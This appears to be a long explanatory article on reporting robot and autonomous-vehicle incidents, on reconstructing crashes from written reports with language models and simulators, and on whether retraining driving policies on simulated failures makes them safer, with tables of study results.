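| A warehouse robot breaks a worker's leg, and a hospital admits the worker | The employer | A short narrative, in states under federal OSHA |
| A warehouse robot stops an inch from a worker | Nobody | Nothing |
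| A warehouse robot drops one package in every thousand | Nobody | Nothing |
| A home robot knocks over a child, who gets a bruise | The maker, but only if it points to a dangerous defect | A complaint, if the parents post one |
| A surgical robot's arm freezes, but the patient is unharmed | The maker, if a repeat would probably cause serious harm | A report in MAUDE |

Near misses and dropped packages would be the most useful for retraining. The maker of a warehouse robot that drops one package in a thousand gets plenty of examples, along with the sensor data from each attempt. Competitors get none of this data, and it seems unlikely that a regulator would require a report for every dropped package.

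The EU's AI Act comes closer to a general rule. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems will have to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They also wanted to regulate machinery mainly under separate legislation, so the duty may cover few factory and warehouse robots. The reports would go to national authorities, not a public database.

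Voluntary databases fill some of the gaps. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. Both depend heavily on what journalists notice, so they will probably record a robot smashing a bus shelter on a Chicago sidewalk but almost certainly miss one smashing a shelf in a locked warehouse.

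### Whether publicity makes reports thinner

Companies behave as if it matters whether the public can read their reports. Tesla's redactions are the clearest evidence, and Goedicke and colleagues thought public access was one reason California's and Massachusetts's mandatory reports were so vague. A company that expects plaintiffs' lawyers to read its narrative has good reason to write only that its car "made contact with a cyclist." Nobody has measured the effect, which would require comparing what companies write when the public can read it with what the same companies write about similar crashes when the public can't.

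The Cruise case supports both sides of the argument over confidentiality. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the company's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the initial collision. Publicity distorted their judgment about what to tell regulators. But confidentiality would not have made Cruise more candid. In private meetings, it tried to show officials the video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, without pointing out that the car had dragged the woman.

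Secrecy has also hidden dangers from people who needed to know about them. For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers report device malfunctions in summaries that did not appear in MAUDE, its public database. Kaiser Health News (2019) found that MAUDE held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while the hidden database held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Surgeons who checked MAUDE would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released the old reports. As defenders of confidentiality would predict, manufacturers had been willing to report malfunctions in private, but those reports did little to help surgeons choose a stapler.

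Aviation's protections for people who report their own mistakes exclude accidents, so they are a better model for reporting near misses than collisions. Without such reports, a regulator usually has no way to find out what happened in a near miss. If a robotaxi brakes just in time for a cyclist, only its operator may know. After a collision, there is often a police report, an injured person and a witness with a phone, so a company has less to gain by keeping quiet.

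The case for openness is therefore strongest for the outside facts of a crash, such as the place, the speeds, the road layout and the parked van. Other people could see most of these, and publishing them reveals little about how a company builds its software. But only the company can explain why the policy lost track of the cyclist, and it will probably explain more fully to an investigator like the ones Britain plans to appoint, who could publish the lesson without the design details.

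NHTSA could make more facts about a vehicle's surroundings public without settling the argument over narratives. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields, so a separate box for whether something blocked the vehicle's view would put an obstruction like the van on the public record even when the narrative was withheld. Each extra box would add to the time companies spend on reports, though, and the agency reduced the number of fields in 2025.

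## Turning written reports into simulated scenarios

Outsiders could learn from an extra box on the federal form that a parked van hid the cyclist, but not how far away the van was or how fast she was riding. A simulator needs both numbers. An engineering firm worked out such numbers for Waymo's Chandler study. Several research groups now use language models for most of this work, which can read a report in seconds and write the files that a simulator runs. How closely the simulation matches the original crash depends on what the report contained and what the simulator can represent.

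### From a report to a running scene

The software first extracts who was involved, where they were, and what they did in what order. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do this with California's collision reports on automated vehicles. The model correctly identified the other road users' type 97.6 percent of the time, their actions 90.2 percent, and their positions 87.8 percent. Some of the errors in actions and positions occurred because the reports left out details.

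Next, the software rebuilds the road. If the record includes coordinates, it can download the actual streets. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) takes them from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and converts them for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Without coordinates, the sketch that investigators draw for some US crash reports may help. Language models read sketches badly, so *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cuts each sketch into small pieces and has the model count the lanes one stretch of road at a time. It still got the lane counts right for only about half of 100 federal crash reports.

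Reports often leave out speeds and paths, so the software has to supply them. The easiest solution is to use default values. When a report gives no speed, Ji and colleagues start a car at 6 meters a second (about 13 miles an hour) and a bicycle at half that. Salsabil and Elbaum use a language model to work backward from the reported speeds, angles and events to where each car must have started.

Li and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm to search for the numbers. It tries many sets of values, keeps the best and recombines them until the vehicles that crashed in the report also crash in the simulator, in the same order. In a test on 50 reports, 92 percent of the resulting scenarios contained a collision, compared with 8 percent when a language model wrote the files unaided. But many combinations of speed and distance can make two cars collide, and the search may settle on one very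 different from the real crash.

The simulator then runs the scene, and the researchers compare it with the report. If they are satisfied with the match, they vary the scene. Ji and colleagues turned 33 scenarios into 4,373 by changing details such as the weather, speeds and traffic lights, and by adding obstacles.

### How 2,295 crash records became 20 scenarios

Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, applied these steps to NHTSA's public file of crashes involving automated driving systems. Most of the records dropped out before a language model read them:

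| Stage | Records left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| All crash records | 2,295 | 100% |
| Narrative not redacted | 1,911 | 83% |
| Both vehicles made movements the simulator could reproduce | 235 | 10% |

It is unclear which years these records cover. Parashar and Fan describe them as records for 2021, but the narratives their software generated from them have dates from 2022 to 2025.

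Redaction removed 384 records, while the limits of the simulator setup removed 1,676. Parashar and Fan kept only crashes in which each vehicle was going straight, turning left or turning right. This excluded crashes in which a robotaxi was backing up or was hit by another car while standing still. If the redacted records resembled the rest, publishing them would have added only about 47 usable crashes. For this method, a more capable simulator would have helped much more than a ban on redaction.

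Parashar and Fan sorted the 235 remaining crashes by four variables, which together make up a template:

- the type of road: an intersection, a traffic circle, or a highway or street
- whether there was a work zone
- the movement of the automated vehicle
- the movement of the other vehicle

Only 14 combinations occurred in the data. In 104 of the crashes, both vehicles were going straight through an intersection with no work zone. Nine crashes were in work zones, and one was in a traffic circle. A random sample of 20 would have been mostly similar intersection crashes. To avoid this, Parashar and Fan used an algorithm to group the records into 20 clusters, based on the template and the wording of the narrative, and made one scenario for each cluster. The traffic-circle crash got its own scenario, but the clusters missed three of the 14 combinations.

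A language model, GPT-5.2, then handled each cluster in three steps:

1. **Paraphrasing.** The model reads real narratives and writes a new one that fits the template and the simulator. The simulator can place vehicles and cones, set target speeds, and make the other vehicle drive normally, brake suddenly, or speed up and then brake.
2. **Writing the scenario.** The model turns the new narrative into settings, such as one of five road maps, the speed of each vehicle and the distance between them at the start.
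3. **Fine-tuning.** After a trial run, the model learns how close the vehicles came to each other. It adjusts speeds and positions to bring them closer without contradicting the narrative.

Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched their templates. In two of the other three, the second vehicle moved in the wrong direction, and the third had a work zone that didn't belong there. Sixteen scenarios did not produce a collision at first, and one round of fine-tuning brought the vehicles closer together in 14 of those. Under the fine-tuning instructions, a gap of less than 2 meters counts as a collision. By that standard, only five of the finished scenarios had a collision, and four of those involved traffic cones.

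The software tested was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed mainly from the distance to the vehicle ahead, rather than a company's driving system. The simulated car often hit cones, and it sometimes braked early and then repeatedly sped up and slowed down even though it had plenty of room. These findings are useful for understanding the formula, but they don't show whether the scenarios would challenge a robotaxi.

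### When the paraphrase replaces the crash

In their paraphrasing instructions, Parashar and Fan ask the model to "propose a new scenario" and give it the real crashes as examples. They exclude crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one from behind, because they wanted to test whether the software brakes in time. The exclusion makes sense, since a car can do little to avoid being rear-ended.

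The instructions also rule out head-on collisions, giving the example of an oncoming car that turns left across the automated vehicle's path. This exclusion matters more, because in the Chandler simulations, every crash that Waymo's software made less severe but could not prevent involved this kind of left turn. A company that relied on these 20 scenarios would miss a situation that is difficult even for a leading system.

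For one cluster, the real narratives contained no useful information about what happened, so the model made up the whole crash. In its version, a driver runs a red light, speeds up briefly and then brakes hard in the middle of the intersection. Three of the other 19 narratives also have a driver who accelerates and then brakes. This is probably because the simulator offers that behavior as a setting, not because so many real drivers did it.

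The published narratives contain errors that the score of 17 out of 20 doesn't capture. In five of them, at least one vehicle moves differently from its template. In another, a car drifts in from the lane to the right of the automated vehicle, but the two collide at the automated vehicle's left front corner. Zhou and colleagues warn in their survey that scenarios written by language models can read coherently but be physically impossible.

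Parashar and Fan present their scenarios as synthetic tests rather than reconstructions, and such tests can still expose weaknesses. But a company using them to learn from a rival's crash would be learning from a category of crash and a language model's story about that category.

### A particular crash or a kind of crash

Salsabil and Elbaum come closest to reproducing individual crashes. They drew 100 records at random from a federal database of fatal crashes. Each record has 1,000 to 1,500 fields, many times more than records in the federal data on automated vehicles. Even so, they couldn't use 35 of the crashes, 17 because the map converter flattens overpasses and tunnels, 10 because information was missing, and 8 because the recorded location was inconsistent. Of the remaining 65, 52 produced a collision in the simulator.

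To count as a success, a simulated collision had to meet three conditions. It had to happen within 5 meters of the reported place, each car had to be going straight or turning as the report described, and the damage had to be in roughly the right part of each car. Investigators describe the location of damage as a position on a clock face, with 12 at the front, and Salsabil and Elbaum allowed an error of two hours. If a report put the damage at 12 o'clock, the simulated damage could be anywhere from 10 o'clock to 2 o'clock. They allowed this much error because drivers often swerve at the last moment and reports don't record it.

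The software makes the location condition easier to meet by giving both cars the reported crash site as their destination. None of the three conditions covers when the drivers noticed each other or whether they braked. The method also handles only crashes between two vehicles, so it can't yet reproduce a collision with a cyclist.

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) describes a method that starts with a written summary and a sketch of a crash between human drivers. A language model uses them to fill in a structured description based on Scenic, a programming language that can describe a scene with ranges instead of fixed values. The researchers compared the model's descriptions of 50 crashes with human-written ones. The model was right every time about the weather and the road, and 97 to 98 percent of the time about what the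 road users did and which traffic rules they broke.

These scores are high partly because the description leaves out the hardest information. It has no field for a vehicle's speed, and the model is instructed to leave out trajectories. In one of the crashes, a driver reportedly fell asleep, drifted across the center line and hit a Volkswagen Beetle head-on. The summary doesn't give either car's speed, but it records that the Beetle spun about 170 degrees and the other car about 40. A crash investigator might use those details to estimate the speeds. The software has no field for them, and when a speed is missing it uses a default of 10 meters a second, or 22 miles an hour. It then runs the crash on a ready-made two-lane road from CARLA. The simulated crash is also head-on, but nobody knows whether its speed matches that of the real one.

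Ji and colleagues set out to identify types of crash. They began with 387 California reports, removed rear-end collisions, which left 180, and then merged similar reports until they had 33 distinct scenarios. The software places each scenario on a randomly chosen road that fits the description. After the researchers corrected the language model's reading errors by hand, 31 of the 33 simulated scenarios matched the reports.

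| Method | What it starts from | What the researchers measured | Result | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parashar and Fan | 235 federal records of automated-vehicle crashes | Match with the four template variables | 17 of 20 | A kind of crash |
| Salsabil and Elbaum | 100 federal records of fatal crashes | Place, point of impact and direction | 52 of 100 | A particular crash, approximately |
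| Safa and colleagues | 50 crash summaries with sketches | Match with descriptions that people wrote | 97% to 100% | One crash's layout and movements, on a stock road |
| Ji and colleagues | 387 California reports on automated vehicles | Match between finished scenario and report | 31 of 33, after corrections by hand | A kind of crash |
| Li and colleagues | 50 federal crash reports with sketches | Whether a collision happens | 92% | A particular crash, with numbers found by search |

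The percentages aren't comparable across these methods because each measures something different. Salsabil and Elbaum report the lowest figure, but only they counted every record they started with and checked where the collision happened.

CrashSim, the generator in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, combines recorded driving with data from real crashes instead of using written reports. It starts with an ordinary scene from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving, and picks a nearby vehicle that could plausibly create a hazard. It then searches a library of real crashes, which other researchers had reconstructed as vehicle movements, for one that began in a similar way. The chosen vehicle follows the pattern of that crash, adapted to the new street. CrashSim produced more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenes this way, none of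 which reproduces a particular crash.

The more detailed records, like those from Chandler, mostly describe mistakes by human drivers, so they can't show why another company's robotaxi overlooked a cyclist.

### One narrative, two causes

Suppose a narrative reads: "The AV was proceeding straight when a cyclist entered its lane from the right. The AV made contact with the cyclist at 12 mph." A real narrative could easily be as short. At least two different failures would fit the one above.

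In one version, the car is passing a parked van at a steady 12 miles an hour. The van hides the cyclist, so the software never detects her and the car hits her without braking. In the other, the car is doing 25 miles an hour on an open street. The software detects the cyclist at the curb but predicts that she will wait. When she pulls out, the car brakes hard for about one second, over about 26 feet, and has slowed to 12 miles an hour when it hits her.

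These failures require different scenarios. If the software didn't account for a cyclist hidden behind the van, it should be trained on scenarios with hidden cyclists, but if it wrongly predicted that the cyclist would wait, it should be trained on scenarios with cyclists who are in plain view and might move. An engineer who guesses the wrong cause could teach the policy to crawl past every parked van without improving its predictions of what a visible cyclist will do.

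A better language model would make fewer mistakes when reading a report and might guess more sensibly, but it couldn't recover a fact that nobody wrote down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete descriptions or missing diagrams can make their system's reconstructions ambiguous or wrong. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found that in some US states 30 to 50 percent of reports on fatal or serious crashes omitted the role of alcohol. Police reports can therefore leave out the most important cause even when a human was driving.

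An event data recorder, which many cars have, would settle part of the question. It typically records the car's speed and its brake and accelerator use over the last 5 to 10 seconds before a crash. A steady 12 miles an hour with no braking would suggest that the car never detected the cyclist, while a sudden drop from 25 would rule that out.

A car may store several of these recordings for one crash, and they can overlap or contain errors. Xu and colleagues used language models to combine written reports, diagrams and recorder data from 277 rear-end crashes, and to identify which vehicle hit which and which recording belonged to the first impact. The models were right in every case, usually in less than a minute. For the 39 crashes with several recordings per impact, two researchers without training in crash reconstruction were right 92 percent of the time and took more than six minutes per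 case. The two researchers later agreed on the correct answers, with another language model pointing out possible conflicts.

Even the right recording may not reveal the cause. If it shows that the car slowed from 25 to 12 miles an hour in the last second, the software may have predicted that the cyclist would wait, or a van may have hidden her until then. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the raw sensor logs and the policy's outputs, which companies guard most closely.

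An outsider can get around some of this uncertainty by building both versions. A good policy should cope with hidden cyclists and with visible ones who might pull out, so the company could test both and train on whichever its software fails. Safa and colleagues similarly replace the unknown numbers in a report with ranges and generate 2,000 variations of each scenario. But ranges cover only what someone thought to include, so if the narrative doesn't mention the van, varying the car's speed won't add one.

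### What the realism checks miss

There is no standard measure of a scenario's quality, so each research group makes up its own. Most of the scores in the table compare a scenario with its source report, so if the report leaves out the van, a scenario without a van still gets a perfect score.

Human judges have the same problem, since they also have only the report. For Safa and colleagues, two people compared 20 of the simulated variations with the original sketches and summaries. They rated more than 80 percent of the best-performing types of scenario a full match. The researchers say the judges agreed closely but give no figure. In the study by Ji and colleagues, three of the researchers reviewed each scenario themselves and discussed any disagreements.

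CrashSim instead compares its scenes statistically, as a group, with real crashes. In real crashes, drivers spend about 32 percent of the sequence in an emergency response, such as hard braking. In CrashSim's scenes the figure is 22 percent, which is still too low but closer than the 12 percent it produces without its library of real crashes. Its mix of crash types is fairly close to the real one, but includes too many lane-change crashes because its source scenes contain many cars driving side by side. This kind of check can reveal a bias across thousands of scenes, but not whether any one scene could have happened.

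The developers also ran five planners, programs that choose a vehicle's path, on the new scenes. The gap between the best and worst planners' normalized scores grew from 0.08 in ordinary driving to 0.58 in the crash scenes. Scenes that separate strong planners from weak ones are useful for testing, but unrealistic scenes could also do this, so the result doesn't show that the crashes are realistic.

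Timing can also make a reconstruction misleading when it is used to test new software. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that replayed road users can't adapt when the tested car departs from the recording. A company that downloads a reconstructed crash would have to adjust the starting positions, as Waymo did for the Chandler crashes, or its software might pass without ever having to react.

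An inaccurate scenario can still expose a real bug. Ji and colleagues ran 1,832 of their scenarios on Autoware, an open-source driving system, and counted 1,788 cases of unexpected behavior. Nearly two-thirds were problems with smoothness, such as jerky acceleration, and 179 were collisions. In one case, they found that the vehicle never started moving because two parts of the software identified the route differently, which left the program waiting forever. Autoware's developers can fix that bug whether or not the scenario resembles the California crash that inspired it. But the bug was Autoware's own, so finding it doesn't mean that anyone learned the lesson of the original crash.

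The most revealing check of a reconstruction would be to run it with the software that was driving in the real crash. If the software avoids the crash, the scenario is probably missing something important, such as the van. None of these research groups could do this with the companies' automated vehicles, because only the manufacturer has the right version of the software. A manufacturer could run the check itself and share the result with the scenario, without sharing any code. If the software crashed again, rivals would know that the scenario contains enough of the original problem to make at least one real system fail.

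## Whether retraining on simulated failures makes driving software safer

A scenario that makes the original software crash again shows engineers what to fix, but most research on crash scenarios doesn't go on to retrain the software. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* tests five planners on CrashSim's scenes and uses a language model to write advice on improving each one, but doesn't retrain any of them. Lu, Wang and colleagues also use human crash data only to build tests.

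Training on failures should help, because many driving policies learn by imitating recorded drives in which nothing went wrong. They have no examples of what to do just before or after a crash. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a model that had learned only from successful drives and often kept accelerating after a collision, sometimes hitting something else.

An experiment on retraining needs a held-out test set of scenes the policy never trained on. It also needs a control, a copy of the policy that gets the same amount of extra training on ordinary driving. Without a control, researchers can't tell whether the simulated failures helped or whether any extra training would have done the same.

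### The first experiments

In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) show how much an experimental control can matter. They worked in the CARLA simulator with a driving policy that receives the true positions of nearby vehicles. Their software adjusted the other cars' steering and acceleration until one hit the policy's car. They kept about 300 crashes that a rule-based expert driver could avoid, used the expert's driving as the correct answer, and held back a fifth of the scenes for testing.

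The original policy crashed in every held-out scene because the software had built each scene around one of its crashes. After training on a mix of failures and ordinary driving, the policy crashed in 28.6 percent of the scenes. A control trained only on more ordinary driving crashed in 57.1 percent, so more than half of the apparent improvement had nothing to do with failure data. The other cars followed fixed paths, so a policy could miss them by driving slightly differently, without getting any better at avoiding collisions.

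The group also tested the policies on 82 routes through busy intersections with hand-written hazards. The original policy crashed on 17.5 percent of them, the control on 19.5 percent, and the policy with mixed training on 8.1 percent. This is better evidence that the failures helped, since the scenes came from a different source and additional ordinary training didn't improve the result.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo used over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. They trained one model to predict which ten-second segments would lead to a collision or near miss if Waymo's own planner took over, then trained a separate driving policy on the hardest 10 percent. They trained the policy partly by imitation of the human drivers and partly by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for coming within a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road.

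On the hardest 1 percent of test segments, this policy collided or left the road in 2.6 percent of runs. The better of two imitation-only policies, which trained on the same hard segments, failed in 4.2 percent. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of the penalties more than that of the hard segments. Across all test segments, the imitation-only policy failed in 2.5 percent of runs and this policy in 2.8 percent, a difference within the variation between training runs.

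*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generated new failures throughout training. It used 400 recorded traffic scenes for training and kept 100 for testing. In each training scene, it predicted several plausible paths for another car and chose the one most likely to hit the car driven by the policy, judging by the policy's last five attempts. The chosen paths therefore changed as the policy improved.

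A policy trained on the unaltered recordings crashed in 43.3 percent of the attack scenes built from the test recordings, and in 19.9 percent of the test recordings when they played back unaltered. Training against changing attacks lowered those rates to 28.2 and 13.4 percent. Training against attacks prepared in advance helped less, lowering them to 37.0 and 17.2 percent. A fixed library of shared scenarios resembles the prepared attacks more than the changing ones.

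### How much of the training should be failures

Training on failures and ordinary driving together combines two goals, which a developer can write as a weighted sum:

total loss = (1 − α) × loss on normal driving + α × loss on failures

The loss measures how far the policy's output is from the desired output, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the loss. The weight α ranges from 0, where training uses no failures, to 1, where it uses only failures. Developers often set α by choosing what share of the training examples are failures. If one example in ten is a failure and all examples count equally, α is 0.1.

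Hanselmann and colleagues also tried α = 1. The resulting policy crashed least often at the hand-written intersections, at 6.1 percent, but it completed an average of 91.9 percent of each route. The policy from mixed training completed 94.4 percent and had a better overall driving score.

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, compared several ratios. They trained a planner on ordinary driving and 1,702 artificial crash scenes, and tested it on 200 more crash scenes from the same generator. To supply the right responses, they used a simulator to score many possible paths in each scene, and the planner learned to predict the scores. Their driving score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress and comfort:

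| Share of training batches with crashes | Score on crash scenes | Score on ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.336 | 0.833 |
| 6% (15 ordinary to 1 crash) | 0.404 | 0.835 |
| 9% (10 to 1) | 0.415 | 0.832 |
| 17% (5 to 1) | 0.411 | 0.802 |

Going from 9 to 17 percent made ordinary driving worse and did not help in the crash scenes. The crash data accounts for only about half of the paper's headline improvement of 56 percent, from 0.266 to 0.415. The 0.266 is the score of a version of the planner that also learned by imitation, and dropping imitation raised the score to 0.336 before any training on crash scenes.

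Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RiskStage*, tested a wider range of proportions with three planners. They inserted a threatening vehicle into reconstructions of real street scenes and fine-tuned each planner with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its data from this altered set. The 0 percent version was a control, trained on reconstructions of the same streets without the added vehicle. Only 78 percent of the scenes in the altered set contained the added hazard, because 151 of the 700 were unchanged.

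When the team checked the planners' paths without letting them drive, the 100 percent setting worked best. It cut collisions in the altered test scenes by 9 to 12 percent relative to the control, or roughly 2 percentage points from a starting rate of about 20 percent. In closed-loop simulation, all three planners did best at 25 or 50 percent. The closed-loop test had only ten scenarios, too few to determine the exact best share, but a team that relied on the easier test would have chosen too high an α.

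The best α differs between these experiments because it depends on the policy, the scenes and how much the team values progress. Developers try several values and keep the one that does well on both kinds of driving. They should do this on scenes that aren't in the final test. Wang and colleagues compared their ratios on the test scenes, which makes the best ratio look slightly better than it is.

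### How failure data makes a policy too cautious

A training set with many failures gives a policy the wrong idea of how common hazards are. Suppose a cyclist rides out from behind 1 in 10,000 parked vans, and a flicker of movement in the van's windows is 100 times likelier when she is there. The policy has to judge how likely a cyclist is when it detects the flicker. Here are the numbers for a million vans:

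| | On real streets | In a training set that is half hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Vans with a cyclist about to appear | 100 | 500,000 |
| Flickers at those vans | 50 | 250,000 |
| Vans with no cyclist | 999,900 | 500,000 |
| Flickers at those vans | about 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Chance of a cyclist after a flicker | about 1% | about 99% |

A policy that learned from the second column treats a 1 percent risk as a near certainty.

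In this case the mistake might not matter much. If hitting a cyclist is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the robot should slow down whenever the chance of a cyclist is above 0.1 percent, which includes when it sees the flicker. The mistake does more damage with weak cues. If the van's color makes a cyclist only twice as likely, the true chance is 0.02 percent and the robot should keep going. The policy trained on the half-hazard set would estimate the chance at 67 percent and slow down for every van of that color.

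Developers can correct for this by reweighting, counting each hazard scene 0.0002 times and each ordinary scene about twice. This restores the true frequencies and brings the answer after a flicker back to 1 percent. The policy still trains on many kinds of hazard, but each has so little influence that the policy may hardly learn from it. Developers can instead train on the half-hazard set and then divide the odds by 9,999. This works only if the model produces a probability, and many policies go straight from camera images to a path. For those policies, the remaining options are to tune α by trial and error or to add hazard-free copies of the scenes, as Luo and colleagues did.

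The early experiments show signs of over-caution. A policy that Zhang and colleagues trained against attacks that followed hand-written rules crashed less often in ordinary traffic than one trained without attacks (15.6 percent compared with 19.9), but it also completed a smaller share of its routes on average (62 percent compared with 73). Waymo's policy covered 88 percent of the distance the human driver had covered, compared with 97 percent for the imitation policy. Lu, Fu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the policy much less safe.

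Forgetting is a separate problem, though it can also make ordinary driving worse. A network uses many of the same parameters for different skills, so changing them to handle a car that cuts in can make it worse at merging. If the new data includes no merges, nothing in the training corrects this. To limit forgetting, developers can keep ordinary driving in the training data and freeze parts of the network so that retraining can't change them.

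### Fifty scenes for one planner

The largest recent improvement came from a very small set of failures. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz first examined why two public research planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, crashed. In about 96 percent of the collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle but still chose a bad path. The team therefore froze the part of each network that detects objects and retrained only the part that makes decisions.

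To find failures, the team copied each planner's decision-making part and fed it the true positions of vehicles instead of video. Searching for ways that another car could hit the planner's car then took little computation, because the software didn't have to render six camera views at each step. The search favored attacks with varied timing and angles. A separate program then looked for an escape path and rejected the 15 percent of attacks that left no reasonable way out. The team rendered 50 of the remaining scenes as video for each planner and repeated them until they made up about 14 percent of the training examples.

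The test was NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator built by other researchers, in which a vehicle blocks the planner's lane, comes at it head-on or approaches from the side. For comparison, the team also trained each planner on the same number of scenes from other sources:

| Training scenes | SparseDrive collisions | DiffusionDrive collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 28.0% | 37.5% |
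| Recovering from its own small errors, no attacker | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses aimed at the recorded human drive | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Retraining on the targeted scenes clearly worked better than retraining on the recovery scenes, which are the closest comparison to a control. In ordinary driving, the retrained planners collided no more often than the originals. The average distance between SparseDrive's paths and the human driver's rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.67 meters.

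DiffusionDrive improved much less when it trained on the scenes aimed at SparseDrive, and still collided in 30.8 percent of runs. This fits the argument that a company's software improves most when trained on its own failures. But the scenes came from a search for each planner's weaknesses, so they may be more specific to one planner than ordinary street hazards are.

The experiment was limited to scenes with one attacking vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. Before retraining, both planners crashed in more than a quarter of the test runs, and halving a rate that high is easier than improving a commercial system that has already trained on many hazards. The retraining also did not cover detection, so it would not have helped the Serve robot that failed to detect the glass of a bus shelter.

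### When training and test scenes share a generator

Every scenario generator produces recurring patterns. For example, the attacking car may start at similar distances or rarely brake. A policy can learn to exploit these patterns, which will then raise its score on tests from the same generator.

The near misses in Seyam and colleagues' comparison came from Challenger, an existing generator that also has its own test. Retraining DiffusionDrive on Challenger scenes cut its collision rate on that test from 1.67 to 0.63 percent, the best result of any training set. In NeuroNCAP, the same retrained planner crashed about as often as the original. A team that ran only the Challenger test could have reported a 62 percent reduction in collisions. The difference may come partly from the type of test, because Challenger checks planned paths against a recording, while NeuroNCAP lets the planner drive.

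Several of the experiments included at least one test from another source. The figures below compare policies trained without failure scenes to policies trained with them. They are collision rates unless marked as scores, where higher is better.

| Experiment | Test scenes from the same generator | Test scenes from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Hanselmann and colleagues | 57% → 29% | 20% → 8% (hand-written intersections) |
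| Zhang and colleagues | 43% → 28% | 20% → 13% (recorded traffic) |
| Wang and colleagues | Score 0.34 → 0.42 | Score 0.26 → 0.40 (ordinary scenes that the planner had failed) |
| Xie and colleagues | About 20% → 18% | Score 0.33 → 0.41 (one planner, ten scenarios in another simulator) |
| Seyam and colleagues | Not reported | 28% → 12% and 38% → 19% (NeuroNCAP) |

The improvements persist in the right-hand column, so the policies must have learned something more general than the quirks of one generator. Wang and colleagues' result on ordinary scenes is weaker evidence, because they chose those scenes for the planner's failures on them, and almost any change to the planner would probably have raised the score. The hand-written intersections and NeuroNCAP are the most convincing tests, because other people designed the hazards and the reductions were large.

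Even an independent test depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. *AETHER* (2026) ran four planners twice through the same scenes, once with other vehicles replaying a recording and once with vehicles that could react. Reactive traffic reduced collisions that were not the planner's fault by about 28 per 100 runs, while collisions that were its fault hardly changed. With replayed traffic, nearly all of the not-at-fault collisions were rear-end collisions, and in most of them the planner had not braked hard. Replayed traffic therefore penalizes a car that drives more slowly than the original human, as policies often do after training on failures. Lu, Fu and colleagues examined 40 failures by Waymo's policy, and in 15 of them a replayed road user hit the car after it had departed from the recording.

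Very little of the training data in these experiments came from real crashes. Most of the generators start with ordinary driving and steer another vehicle into the policy's path. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) does the same with recorded drives, and reports that planners became more robust after fine-tuning on the generated collisions. Wang and colleagues gave their generator text from real crash reports, but it produced only 517 usable scenes in 53,510 attempts, compared with 1,902 from prompts they wrote for the purpose, so they trained on the invented crashes.

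*AccidentSim* (2025) builds its scenes from real accident reports. A policy trained on 4,000 scenarios had an average collision rate of 7.3 percent on 1,000 test scenarios, compared with 11.2 percent for ChatScene, a rival method. This suggests crash reports can make good training material. But the 35 percent reduction the paper reports is relative to ChatScene, not to the policy before retraining.

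A more convincing test of the argument for sharing would take a policy that already drives well, train it on crashes reported before a certain date, and test it on later crashes reconstructed by a different team. So far, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that research planners crash less in simulation after training on artificial failures, especially failures designed to target their own weaknesses.

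### Looking up crash reports instead of retraining

Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*, use crash reports to judge driving decisions without a simulator or any retraining. A language model first rewrites each federal crash narrative from the driver's point of view and sorts it into parts, such as the road, the obstacles and what the driver did. It does the same with recordings of safe driving. When the system gets a new scene and a proposed action, such as moving slightly to the left, it retrieves the most similar crashes and safe drives. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, uses them to label the action unsafe, safe or reasonable. A reasonable action is one that is safe and that a sensible driver would probably take. Stopping on an empty road, for example, may be safe but isn't reasonable.

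The researchers tested this on 1,275 pairs of scenes and actions that people had labeled, with equal numbers in each category:

| What the model could look up | Reasonable actions it recognized | Unsafe actions it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 72% |
| Safe drives only | 27% | 68% |
| Safe drives and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

Access to crash reports made the model less cautious. With only safe drives to consult, it classified 41 percent of the reasonable actions as unsafe. Patrikar and colleagues argue that without examples of real failures, the model treats any assertive move as dangerous.

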